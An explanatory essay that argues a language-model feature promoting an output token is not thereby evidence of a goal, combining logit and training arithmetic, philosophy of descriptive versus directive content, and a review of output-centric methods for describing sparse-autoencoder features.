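# Why promoting an output token need not show that a language model has a goal

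## How a feature raises the probability of a token, and two kinds of content

A language model is a computer system that calculates how probable each possible next word is in a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these systems, have found internal parts that, when active, make a certain word more likely to come next. A natural name for such a part describes its effect. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the names "say a capital" and "say Austin" to two groups of parts inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

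These names are phrased as orders, but developers train a language model to predict text, and in such a system making a word more probable may amount to no more than predicting it. Taken literally, the names imply that the model contains something like an instruction to produce the word "Austin", or even a goal of producing it. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough interpretations, so the wording of these two matters little by itself, but the literal reading is tempting for any feature that promotes a token. Philosophers have long distinguished content that describes from content that directs. Applying that distinction here requires some idea of how part of a model makes a word more probable, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

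### From text to probabilities

The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German title by Einstein in which 12 words become 27 tokens. In English, most common words are single tokens, so the difference hardly matters for the examples below.

The model turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, while the layers between them work on each position separately. By the top of the stack, the vector at the last position holds whatever the model has gathered about what comes next. A final step turns this vector into one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The scores are called logits, and they can be any numbers, including negative ones. To get probabilities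 out of them the model applies a function called softmax:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the text so far is "After a year of evening classes in Italian, we are flying to", and the vocabulary has only three tokens, Paris, Rome and London, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. (Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.) The exponentials of the logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose some part of the model becomes active and adds 2 to Rome's logit, leaving the other two unchanged. Rome's exponential rises to 20.09 and the sum to 28.47.

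| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.71 |
| London | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Paris has lost more than half its probability although its logit did not change. Only the differences between logits matter, so a part that added 2 to all three would change no probability. Adding 2 to Rome alone multiplies the odds of Rome against each rival by exp(2), about 7.4, and leaves the odds of Paris against London unchanged. The same addition can therefore have very different effects, depending on the token's starting probability. Here it makes Rome the most probable token. If Rome had started at one in a thousand, it would have ended at about seven in a thousand, and a reader of the model's output would probably never notice.

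Researchers call the part that added the 2 a feature, meaning a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that they can study as one variable. They disagree about what exactly should count as a feature, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, but a simple picture is enough here. The vector at some layer can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a fixed direction in that space, and its activation measures how strongly the arrow points that way. In the final step, each token has its own direction, and the token's logit measures how well the arrow lines up with it. So a feature directly promotes Rome to the extent that the feature's direction agrees with Rome's. If the agreement is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the logit.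 This picture leaves out a rescaling that real models apply just before the final step. It also leaves out indirect effects, in which a feature in an early layer activates features in later layers that then promote the token.

Through either route, the feature changes the model's output probabilities, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose viewing a feature as an update to the model's output distribution. "Output promotion" here means raising the probability of certain next tokens.

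### Scoring a text and writing one

A language model's list of next-token probabilities does not by itself produce text. One use of the list is to score text that already exists. For example, if a sentence in a letter about a holiday ends with the name of a city, the model's output gives the probability of that city given the words before it. The probability of the whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the actual tokens before it.

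The same list of probabilities can also be used to generate text, when only the opening words of the letter exist. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin present this repeated drawing, called sampling, as the step that turns a predictive model into a generative one. In the example, the feature raises the expected number of letters that continue with "Rome" from 24 in a hundred to 71. Some programs always take the most probable token instead, and the feature then changes the output from "Paris" every time to "Rome" every time.

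Given the same text so far, the model computes the same logits whether it is scoring a letter or generating text, and the feature adds the same 2. The difference is in how an outside program uses the result. During generation, the program uses the probabilities to help choose the next word, whereas a letter being scored already contains its next word, which the probabilities can't change.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses the model for scoring. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. One player picks a passage, and the other guesses it word by word from left to right. After a wrong guess, the first player supplies the right word, and the guesser continues from the correct text. In pretraining, the model plays the guesser over billions of tokens. After its guesses, the training procedure adjusts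 its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the right word would have been more probable.

The procedure measures each error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the letter reads "flying to Rome", the feature in the example cuts this error from 1.41 to 0.35, but if it reads "flying to Paris", the feature raises the error from 0.41 to 1.35. So pretraining will tend to favour a feature like this one if, in the texts where it is active, Rome comes next often enough for the reductions in error to outweigh the increases.

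Suppose the letter reads "flying to Paris to see the Louvre". The model put most of its probability on Rome, so it receives the larger penalty. At the next step, the text it receives still contains "Paris", because the training procedure always supplies the true preceding words. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. When the same model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues. If it samples "Rome", it is then likely to mention the Colosseum and unlikely to mention the Louvre.

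People use the phrase "next-token prediction" for both teacher-forced training and generation, or "autoregressive inference", but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the two need separate treatment. Let p be the opening text and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on the true continuation. Teacher-forced training adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of the terms log P(rᵢ given p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁), averaged over the training texts. In generation, the program draws each new token from P(· given p, r̂₁ … r̂ᵢ₋₁), where the hats mark tokens that the model itself produced earlier. Bachmann and Nagarajan repeat a familiar worry that errors compound during generation. If each token has a 0.01 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 0.86. Errors cannot compound this way during teacher forcing, because the model predicts each token from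 the true preceding text and not from its own earlier output.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. The models behind chat assistants go through further stages. One is instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict fixed texts, but the texts are now instructions and good responses to them. Later stages can include reward training, in which people or programs grade the model's own outputs and the training makes the better-graded ones more likely. The base model is the simplest case for asking about goals because it has never been rewarded for its outputs.

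### Describing a feature by its inputs or by its outputs

A researcher who wants to briefly describe the feature that added 2 to Rome could run the model over a large collection of texts and look at the passages in which the feature is most active. She might find a recipe for risotto, a review of a Verdi opera, a complaint about trains out of Milan, and the sentence about evening classes, and describe the feature as "text about Italian things". This is an input-centric description, meaning that it describes a feature by the text that activates it.

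Or she could look at what the feature does instead of what activates it. She strengthens the feature while the model runs, which is called steering, and records which tokens become more likely. Rome gains the most probability, so she labels the feature "promotes Rome". This is an output-centric description, meaning that it describes a feature by the tokens it promotes.

The researcher can't work out either description from the other. Since her feature responds to risotto and Verdi, she might have expected it to promote "pasta" or the names of composers. If she knew only that it promotes "Rome", she couldn't tell whether Italian recipes or news about the Pope activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore treat describing a feature as a two-part problem, and they report a feature that responds to text about business competition and promotes words to do with war. Combining both parts gives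 the researcher a more informative description of her feature, which is that it makes "Rome" more likely as the model's next token when a text concerns Italian things.

However, "text about Italian things" sounds like a description of the text, while "promotes Rome" sounds like a description of what the feature does, and is easily taken to mean "say Rome". Something about the feature may justify that reading, or the reading may come only from the choice to describe the feature by its effect on the output. To tell which, we need to know what would make the feature's content an instruction.

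### The shopping list and the inventory

Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) explains the two kinds of content with a grocery list, an example taken from Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list can be used to tell someone what to buy or to record what someone has bought. Suppose the list has butter on it but the bag has margarine in it. The mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, and in the list if it is an inventory. In an entry on Anscombe's book *Intention* in Routledge's encyclopedia of philosophy, a detective who has followed the shopper corrects a mismatch by changing his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket.

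The inventory has descriptive content, which represents how things are and can be accurate or inaccurate. The shopping list has directive content, which specifies what someone is to do or bring about and can be satisfied or unsatisfied, but not false. Many philosophers call these "indicative" and "imperative" content, after the grammatical moods of "the door is shut" and "shut the door".

This way of drawing the line relies on somebody for whom a mismatch counts as a mistake, and there may be nobody like that inside an animal or a machine. Millikan appeals instead to what she calls proper functions. Very roughly, a thing's proper function is what things of its type have done that explains why they still exist. The blink reflex's function is to keep foreign matter out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out. A representation is directive when its function is to guide whatever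 uses it to bring about the state represented. Desires are her standard example, even though most go unfulfilled. A representation is descriptive when the state represented has to obtain for the user, guided in the normal way, to perform its own function. My belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help me stay dry, in the way beliefs are supposed to help, only if there is an umbrella there. Millikan also holds that some representations, such as a hen's food call to her chicks, describe and direct at once.

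Two points about the list carry over to language models. First, neither reading a list nor checking it against the bag shows which kind it is, because the word "butter" is the same in both kinds and both match the bag when all goes well. Second, a list written before the shopping can still be descriptive, because it can be a forecast. Suppose a neighbour who knows the shopper's habits writes down on Friday night what will be in the bag on Saturday. If her list includes butter and the shopper comes home with margarine, the error is in her list, not in what the shopper bought.

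The description "promotes Rome" identifies a token and the feature's effect on its probability, which rises from 0.24 to 0.71 in the example. It doesn't specify whether the feature's content is a forecast that the next token will be Rome or an instruction to produce it. If the feature is active and the next token turns out to be Paris, we can describe the result as a mistaken forecast or as an instruction that was not followed. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions.

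## The argument that promoting a token is making a prediction

The case for reading "promotes Rome" as part of a forecast can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A base model's output is a probability distribution that training has fitted to what came next in a corpus, meaning a large fixed body of text.
2. A feature that promotes a token contributes to that distribution.
3. Such a contribution is good or bad according to how likely the token was, whatever anyone wants the text to say.
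4. Directive content has a satisfaction condition, and this condition can fail even when the estimate was accurate.

So a feature's promotion of a token does not, on its own, establish that the feature has directive content.

The conclusion is about only one kind of evidence, so someone who thinks language models have many goals could accept it. The premises don't support the stronger claim that a language model only predicts and therefore has no goals, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises, which are philosophical, while the first two are mostly arithmetic.

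### Why training fits the output to frequencies

Machine-learning researchers have a name for the error that pretraining reduces: the cross-entropy loss. Write zᵢ for the logit of token i and pᵢ for its probability. Let yᵢ be 1 for the token that came next, which we can call c, and 0 for every other token. Then the loss is

L = −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

To reduce the loss, the training procedure has to work out how it changes when each logit moves a little. The term −z_c changes at a rate of −1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others, which is −yᵢ. The rate for the other term is exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), which is just the softmax formula again, so it equals pᵢ. Adding the two gives

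∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

In the holiday letter example, before the feature has added anything, if the letter reads "Rome", the gradients are 0.67 for Paris, −0.76 for Rome and 0.09 for London. Training adjusts the weights to move each logit against its gradient, so it raises Rome's logit and lowers the other two, with the strongest push down on Paris's. If the letter reads "Paris", training raises Paris's logit instead.

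Each letter pushes towards whatever word it happens to contain. Now suppose the corpus has 100 letters that the model can't tell apart up to this point, of which 70 continue with Rome, 25 with Paris and 5 with London. Write qᵢ for these frequencies. The average gradient is pᵢ − qᵢ, and it disappears only when every probability equals the corresponding frequency. The average loss leads to the same place:

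−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum on the right depends only on the letters. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same, so no output can do better on average than the true frequencies.

The table shows what this means for the feature that promotes Rome.

| Amount added to Rome's logit | Probability of Rome | Average loss over the 100 letters |
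|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.61 |

Adding 2 is almost ideal, while adding 6 makes the model's predictions worse than they would be without the feature. Training strengthens the feature's effect when "Rome" follows more often than the model estimates, and weakens it when "Rome" follows less often. If the feature's job were to get "Rome" written, a larger addition would always be better.

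Real training is messier than this. Long passages rarely occur twice, so the group of "letters the model can't tell apart" depends on which differences the model has learned to detect. The model also uses the same weights for every context, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) accordingly describes the result of pretraining as an approximation to the conditional distribution of language. An approximation is enough for premise 1, which is about the direction in which training pushes the model.

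Premise 2 needs a small refinement because, strictly, a feature that promotes a token only contributes to the whole model's prediction. Many other features also affect that token's logit. Similarly, a meteorologist might add two degrees to a computer's forecast because the weather station is in a city. Her adjustment isn't itself a forecast, and we judge it by whether it improves the final figure. A feature that lowered Rome's logit could likewise improve the model's output even where Rome was the most likely word, if other features had raised the logit too much.

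### Scoring a thriller

Suppose a publisher uses a base model to measure how predictable its manuscripts are. In one of them, a thriller, the villain has tied the detective to a chair and turns to his henchman to speak. The next word in the manuscript is "Kill". Without one active feature, the model would give this word a probability of 0.10, but the feature adds 2 to the word's logit, which raises the probability to 0.45. The publisher's program records this probability and moves on to the next word. At the end, it displays a predictability score for the chapter.

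The model has only estimated how likely the villain's order was to come next in a story the novelist had already written. A researcher looking inside the model would find a feature that promotes "Kill", and she might well label it "say kill", even though the model hasn't said anything. If the villain had said "Untie him" instead, the feature's only effect would have been to make the model's prediction slightly less accurate.

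The publisher could use the same model to write thrillers. Given the same opening, a program that samples from the output would produce "Kill" 45 times in a hundred instead of 10. The feature still adds the same 2 as before, although this looks much more like carrying out an instruction. If its contribution was part of an estimate when the program was scoring, it is hard to see how sampling a word from that estimate could make the contribution an order.

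The thriller doesn't prove that the feature lacks directive content. Someone who favours the instruction reading can reply that the promotion is still an order, but one that scoring prevents anyone from carrying out, just as a person whose arm is paralysed can still intend to lift it and an order lost in the post is still an order. But we have other grounds for calling the lost letter an order, such as the officer who wrote it and the army's practice of obeying such letters. For the feature, we have only the promotion, and a base model's training has consisted entirely of scoring.

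The effect on what gets written also depends on the program outside the model. Suppose the publisher wants to avoid clichés, so its writing program rejects any word with a probability above 0.4. The feature now keeps "Kill" out of the story by raising the word's probability past the limit. An instruction to say "Kill" would defeat itself here, whereas an estimate that "Kill" is likely would be exactly what the program uses to filter out clichés. This doesn't refute the instruction reading either. If a surgeon rerouted a motor nerve to the wrong muscle, that wouldn't show that the brain had never sent commands. But it does show that we can infer little from a feature's effect on the output until we know what uses the output.

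Linguists use models to score text much as the imaginary publisher does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe tests in which researchers give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Including "cabinet" lets them check whether the model is following the subject or just the nearest noun. In related experiments, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so that information had helped cause the model to promote the right verb. Still, the obvious description of the information is that it represents the subject as plural, and few people would call it an order to say "are".

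### Accurate estimates and failed instructions

Premise 3 makes likelihood the only standard for a base model's output. A reader may hope the detective survives, and the publisher may want less violence in its list, but neither wish affects whether 0.45 was a good estimate. Truth isn't a separate standard either. If people writing about a myth usually repeat it, a feature that promotes the false continuation lowers the loss. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the general point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that models trained only in this way have no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language.

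A language model may have the goal of reducing its loss, but this would be a goal of predicting well. A forecaster who badly wants to be right about Saturday's rain needn't want it to rain, at least as long as her forecast can't affect the weather. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) mention reducing loss as an obvious candidate for a language model's drive, but they wouldn't necessarily expect so abstract a goal to be psychological. They compare it with the idea that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't particularly think about.

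Premise 4 relies on the contrast between accuracy, the standard for an inventory, and satisfaction, the standard for a shopping list. A probability can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose that "Rome" follows in 71 of every 100 letters like ours and the model gives it a probability of 0.71, but the program samples "Paris". An instruction to write "Rome" would not be satisfied, but the estimate is still accurate, because a probability of 0.71 allows for "Paris" to be sampled. Now suppose that "Rome" follows in only 10 of every 100 letters, the model still gives it 0.71, and the program samples "Rome". The instruction would be satisfied even though the estimate is inaccurate.

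So a person who thinks the feature means "say Rome" has to explain why drawing "Paris" in the first situation counts as a failure. The promotion can't explain it, since the feature had made its full contribution before the program drew anything. The person would need some further fact about how the feature arose or what the rest of the system does with it.

Premise 4 allows a feature to describe and direct at once, like the hen's food call that Millikan discusses. The call can be accurate about the food and still fail to bring the chicks, so its directive content can fail even when its descriptive content is correct. A feature with both kinds of content would also need a separate way for its directive content to fail. The feature might instead have no content of either kind. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, allows for states that shape what a system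 does without representing anything, so if promotion fails to establish that a feature is an instruction, it doesn't follow that the feature is a prediction.

### Training history or present use

The argument depends on a base model's history. Many philosophers tie content to history, though a critic may object that what matters is what people do with the model now. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics (2026)*, an abstract for a conference on philosophy and psychology, illustrates these philosophers' view with frogs. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs to flourish by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function in frogs today, and it represents flies. Supporters of this view treat training as the counterpart of natural selection. A base model's features would then get their functions from scoring, which fits premise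 3 well.

The abstract defends a different view, that function comes from use. An AI system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, however it was trained. A part of the system gets its function from how it contributes, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, forming those structures was still the minerals' function.

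If a feature's function depends on how it is used, one feature could have different functions in the publisher's two programs. It helps measure how predictable manuscripts are in the scoring program and helps produce stories in the thriller-writing program, where likelihood is no longer the only standard. A perfectly accurate estimate may work badly for a publisher that wants surprising stories. Premise 3 is therefore less secure on this view of function.

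But something can have a function in producing a result without having directive content. The minerals help make concrete durable, but they contain no instruction for it to last. To have directive content, a feature in the writing program would need the function of guiding something towards an outcome, and its usefulness to the publisher doesn't establish that it has this function. The deployment view can thus weaken premise 3 without overturning the conclusion.

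Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, take a position between these two. They argue that a new use changes what a thing is for only if it comes with further development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer developed it for play, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that it is still just a water displacer.

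Grzankowski and colleagues use this test to argue that chat assistants are more than predictors, because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice. By the same test, a base model that someone uses to write stories is like WD-40, in that nobody has adjusted it for the new job. Its features are still the ones that scoring produced. The deployment view disagrees about this case. The test seems the better guide to what a feature in a base model is for, since the new use hasn't shaped anything inside the model. The deployment view may be more helpful to an engineer who wants to know why a product fails. For models that developers have trained by reward, the test doesn't support premise 3 in this way.

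### What "next-token predictor" describes

Critics of artificial intelligence often call language models "just next-token predictors", and the argument can sound like a technical version of that slogan. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. They accept that a model assembles its sentences by prediction, but ask why the description should stop there, when one could go down a level and say that the model merely multiplies numbers. They argue that we don't stop at the numbers because training adjusted them for the sake of predicting tokens. Training a model further to give advice is then an equally good reason to go up a level and describe it as giving advice.

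Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that predicting tokens doesn't explain what a particular model can do. Suppose developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. Both predict tokens, but the first can name the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s and can't explain how to whisk an egg. To explain this, we need to know what each model has learned about how many tokens fit together. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the slogan with the view that evolution is only about genes. Organisms copy and pass on genes, but a biologist who ignores how whole genomes and organisms work will miss a lot of what evolution does.

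Millière and Buckner call the mistake behind this argument the "redescription fallacy". Their 2024 paper gives the example of someone who argues that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. In their 2026 survey, they write that people who argue this way about language models overlook the training that follows pretraining, and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what it does. Lin adds that the same kind of predictor can be part of very different systems. When researchers connected a language model to online genetics databases, the combination scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting tokens at every step, but some of those tokens worked as database queries.

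These objections are right about the slogan, and they would defeat an argument that began "a language model does nothing but predict". Premise 1 is only about what a base model's output is and what training fitted it to. It leaves open how the model produces that output, which may be a complex process. To estimate a villain's next word, for example, it helps to keep track of what the villain wants, who else is in the room and what sort of book this is. A representation of what the villain wants would be about a goal but still descriptive, just as a biographer can record an ambition without sharing it. Premise 1 is also compatible with the possibility that some models might predict well by choosing an ending and working out which words would lead there. Whether any of them do depends on their internal workings.

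The piano example is also a reason not to read goals into features too quickly. "Hammers strike strings" describes the piano at a level where harmony doesn't appear, so it can't show whether harmony is present. "Raises the logit of Rome by 2" describes a feature at a similar level, so it can't show whether a goal is present.

### When producing text is the only action

We usually distinguish forecasts from intentions by comparing what people say with what they do. If a shopper comes home without something on their shopping list, they go back to the shop to get it, whereas a neighbour who had listed what they expected the shopper to buy crosses that item out.

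Smith and colleagues argue that this kind of evidence is scarce for language models that only converse, because such models have no strong distinction between acting and communicating. They hold that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can guess the third. We know a dog's basic drives fairly well, so we can work out what it believes about unattended food from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. A person's actions may reveal that she doesn't mean what she says, but a model that only produces text can act only by producing more text.

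Those who think the model has goals might argue that producing words is the only thing it can do, so a feature that promotes "Rome" promotes an action and is naturally called an instruction. But many states lead to actions without representing them. Their opponents might say that generating text is only reading a forecast aloud. Yet if the shopper always bought whatever was on the neighbour's list, we might wonder whether the list was still a forecast. The missing distinction between writing and acting favours neither side, and it makes the dispute hard to settle from text alone. Smith and colleagues suggest looking at models that take more tangible actions, such as coding agents, whose behaviour could contradict what they write.

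### How much the argument leaves open

The conclusion can be put in terms of probability. Let D be the hypothesis that a feature has the directive content "say Rome", and let F be the hypothesis that it contributes to a forecast of Rome. When a researcher finds that the feature promotes Rome, the odds between these hypotheses should change as follows:

new odds of D against F = old odds × P(promotion given D) / P(promotion given F)

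We would expect promotion under either hypothesis, so the fraction is close to 1 and the new odds are close to the old ones. The discovery counts against a third hypothesis, that the feature records something about the text and never affects the output. But it gives researchers little new reason to think that the model has goals, though any good reasons they already had still stand.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that even if language models have rich internal representations, it isn't clear that these play the right role in producing behaviour to count as beliefs or desires. This doubt applies to both readings of the feature, since contributing to a forecast isn't enough to make the feature a belief.

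Some researchers looking for goals have tested for more than token promotion. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tried to find an internal state in a code-writing model that encodes the next step of a task separately from the tokens that carry it out. They recorded the outputs of 122 attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers, just before the model began a step such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They then copied these outputs into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language. The model then performed at least part of the original step about 87% of the time on average, using the tokens that the new language required.

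A list of promoted tokens would miss what this state contributes, because the tokens change with the language while the step stays the same. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the state a goal, meaning that it forms before the action, can lead to it by different routes and persists while the model carries it out. Their model was also trained further after pretraining, so premise 1 doesn't straightforwardly apply to it. But the transfer between languages doesn't by itself show whether the state is a goal or a forecast about steps rather than tokens. A state that meant "a palindrome check comes next" could carry over to the new language just as well as one that meant "write a palindrome check".

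## What output-centric descriptions of features measure

The feature that promotes "Rome" was a made-up example, so its effect on the logits was given. With a real feature, researchers have to find out which tokens it promotes. They can calculate an answer from the model's weights without running the model, or run the model with the feature amplified and record which tokens' logits rise.

Most of the features in this research come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to break down a model's activity at one layer into simpler parts. If x is the vector at that layer, the autoencoder computes

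a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line turns x into a long list of feature activations, a, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line approximates x by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by its activation. So each feature has a direction in W_enc that determines what activates it and a direction in W_dec that it adds to the model's activity. An output-centric description describes the effects of the direction in W_dec.

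### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The calculation from the weights uses the logit lens, which the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced for a slightly different purpose. A model normally turns its vector into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to the vector at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. When GPT-2 was given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at one of the earlier layers was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

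To use the lens on a feature, a researcher puts the feature's own direction v in place of the whole vector:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and W_U contains one direction for each token. The result, w, gives each token a score. Computing it takes only one matrix multiplication and no input text. If "Rome" and "Roma" have the highest scores, the researcher concludes that the feature promotes them.

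The method assumes that a direction in a middle layer means what it would mean in the final layer. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives this assumption as the method's main limitation. nostalgebraist suggests that the assumption often holds because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve the meaning of directions from one layer to the next. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same probabilities, and the method would then produce nonsense.

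A token's score also doesn't show which meaning of the word applies. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence in which a programmer has reproduced a crash and "filed a". The lens scores "bug" above "insect" here, but "bug" has a single direction for both software faults and insects, so the score can't distinguish between them.

nostalgebraist describes the scores at each layer as what GPT "believes" about the next token. Researchers who name a feature "say Austin" rely on much the same arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't be what makes one name sound like a belief and the other like an order.

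### Amplifying a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the projection method VocabProj, and they compare it with a method called TokenChange, which runs the model. For TokenChange, they took 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and recorded the model's logits at every position. They then reran the passages while holding one feature's activation at a high value. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and ranked the tokens by this average. They gave the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens to another language model, which wrote a description of the feature.

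TokenChange measures the effect of amplifying a feature, whereas VocabProj infers a feature's effect from a projection. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which uses projections to inspect steering directions, notes that they don't directly measure how token probabilities change during generation. A projection leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. TokenChange includes what those layers do, but it amplifies the feature to an activation that the feature may rarely reach by itself, and in passages that may have nothing to do with it. Averaging the effect can also hide a lot of variation. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), earlier experiments found that the effect of steering depends on the prompt and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

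### Testing the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both kinds of output-centric description with input-centric descriptions, which a language model generated from the texts that most strongly activated each feature. They tested the descriptions on thousands of features from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

The input test checks whether a description predicts what activates the feature. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five.

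Their output test measures whether the description predicts what the feature does. The researchers give the model openings such as "I think" and let it write up to 25 tokens with the feature amplified. They do the same with two other randomly chosen features. A judge, also a language model, then sees the description and the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

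Input-centric descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-centric descriptions on the output test, often by a large margin. Descriptions that combined all three methods beat each method alone on both tests, except that one more elaborate input-centric method stayed slightly ahead on the input test. For Gemma-2, the combination improved on the best single method by 6–10%. The best scores on the output test were still only about 66% for features of the main vector that runs through the layers, and 45–50% for features of the layers that work on each position separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy.

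Passing the output test shows that a description matches the text the model writes when the feature is amplified. The description "words about war" will match a text full of battles whether the feature represents a prediction that such words come next or a goal of producing them, so the judge doesn't have to decide which it is.

A blog post about the same work describes a Gemma-2 feature that fits the forecasting reading naturally. It responds most strongly to words such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "week" and "year". People often write "election year" and "inauguration day", so a model that predicts text well needs something like this feature. The post also describes a hypothetical feature that responds to dangerous requests and promotes refusal. Its description has the same form, even though promoting refusal sounds much more like a decision. In both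 cases, certain inputs activate the feature, and certain outputs become more likely.

The promoted tokens can also help researchers find what activates a feature. Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their collection activates it, and up to 29% of features are dead in some of the Gemma-2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and wrote new inputs based on the tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange. These inputs activated 62% of the dead features in the main vector, but only 9.1% of those in the other layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough.

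So these features weren't dead, but the collection of texts contained nothing that activated them. The result also raises a doubt about the word "promotes". If the tokens a feature supposedly promotes are the same ones that activate it, the list may only repeat what the feature detects.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed two scores that help with this doubt. Both start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature. Call this list ℓ. To get the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, and take the token in each sentence where the activation peaks:

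input score = share of these peak tokens that are in ℓ

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without strong amplification of the feature. Each time, they find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest, and calculate

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. For a token at or near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the score is close to the probability that the amplified model gives to the likeliest token in ℓ.

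The sample contained 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. In the first half of each model's layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

For one of those few features, the top tokens in ℓ were forms of "contact", but amplifying the feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another had "long" at the top and produced "term". The amplified model seems to have continued from "contact" and "long" even though those words weren't in the text.

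The early-layer result depends partly on Gemma-2's design, which uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into output scores. The lens can therefore make an early feature that detects "contact" look like one that predicts it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared Gemma-2 with Llama-3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices. Using the lens on Llama, they found almost no early-layer features with a coherent set of promoted tokens, while more than half of the last-layer features had one. When they compared each feature's detecting direction with the input matrix, they found many token-like features in the early layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. The input score relies on the lens, so it would probably miss many of Llama's early detectors.

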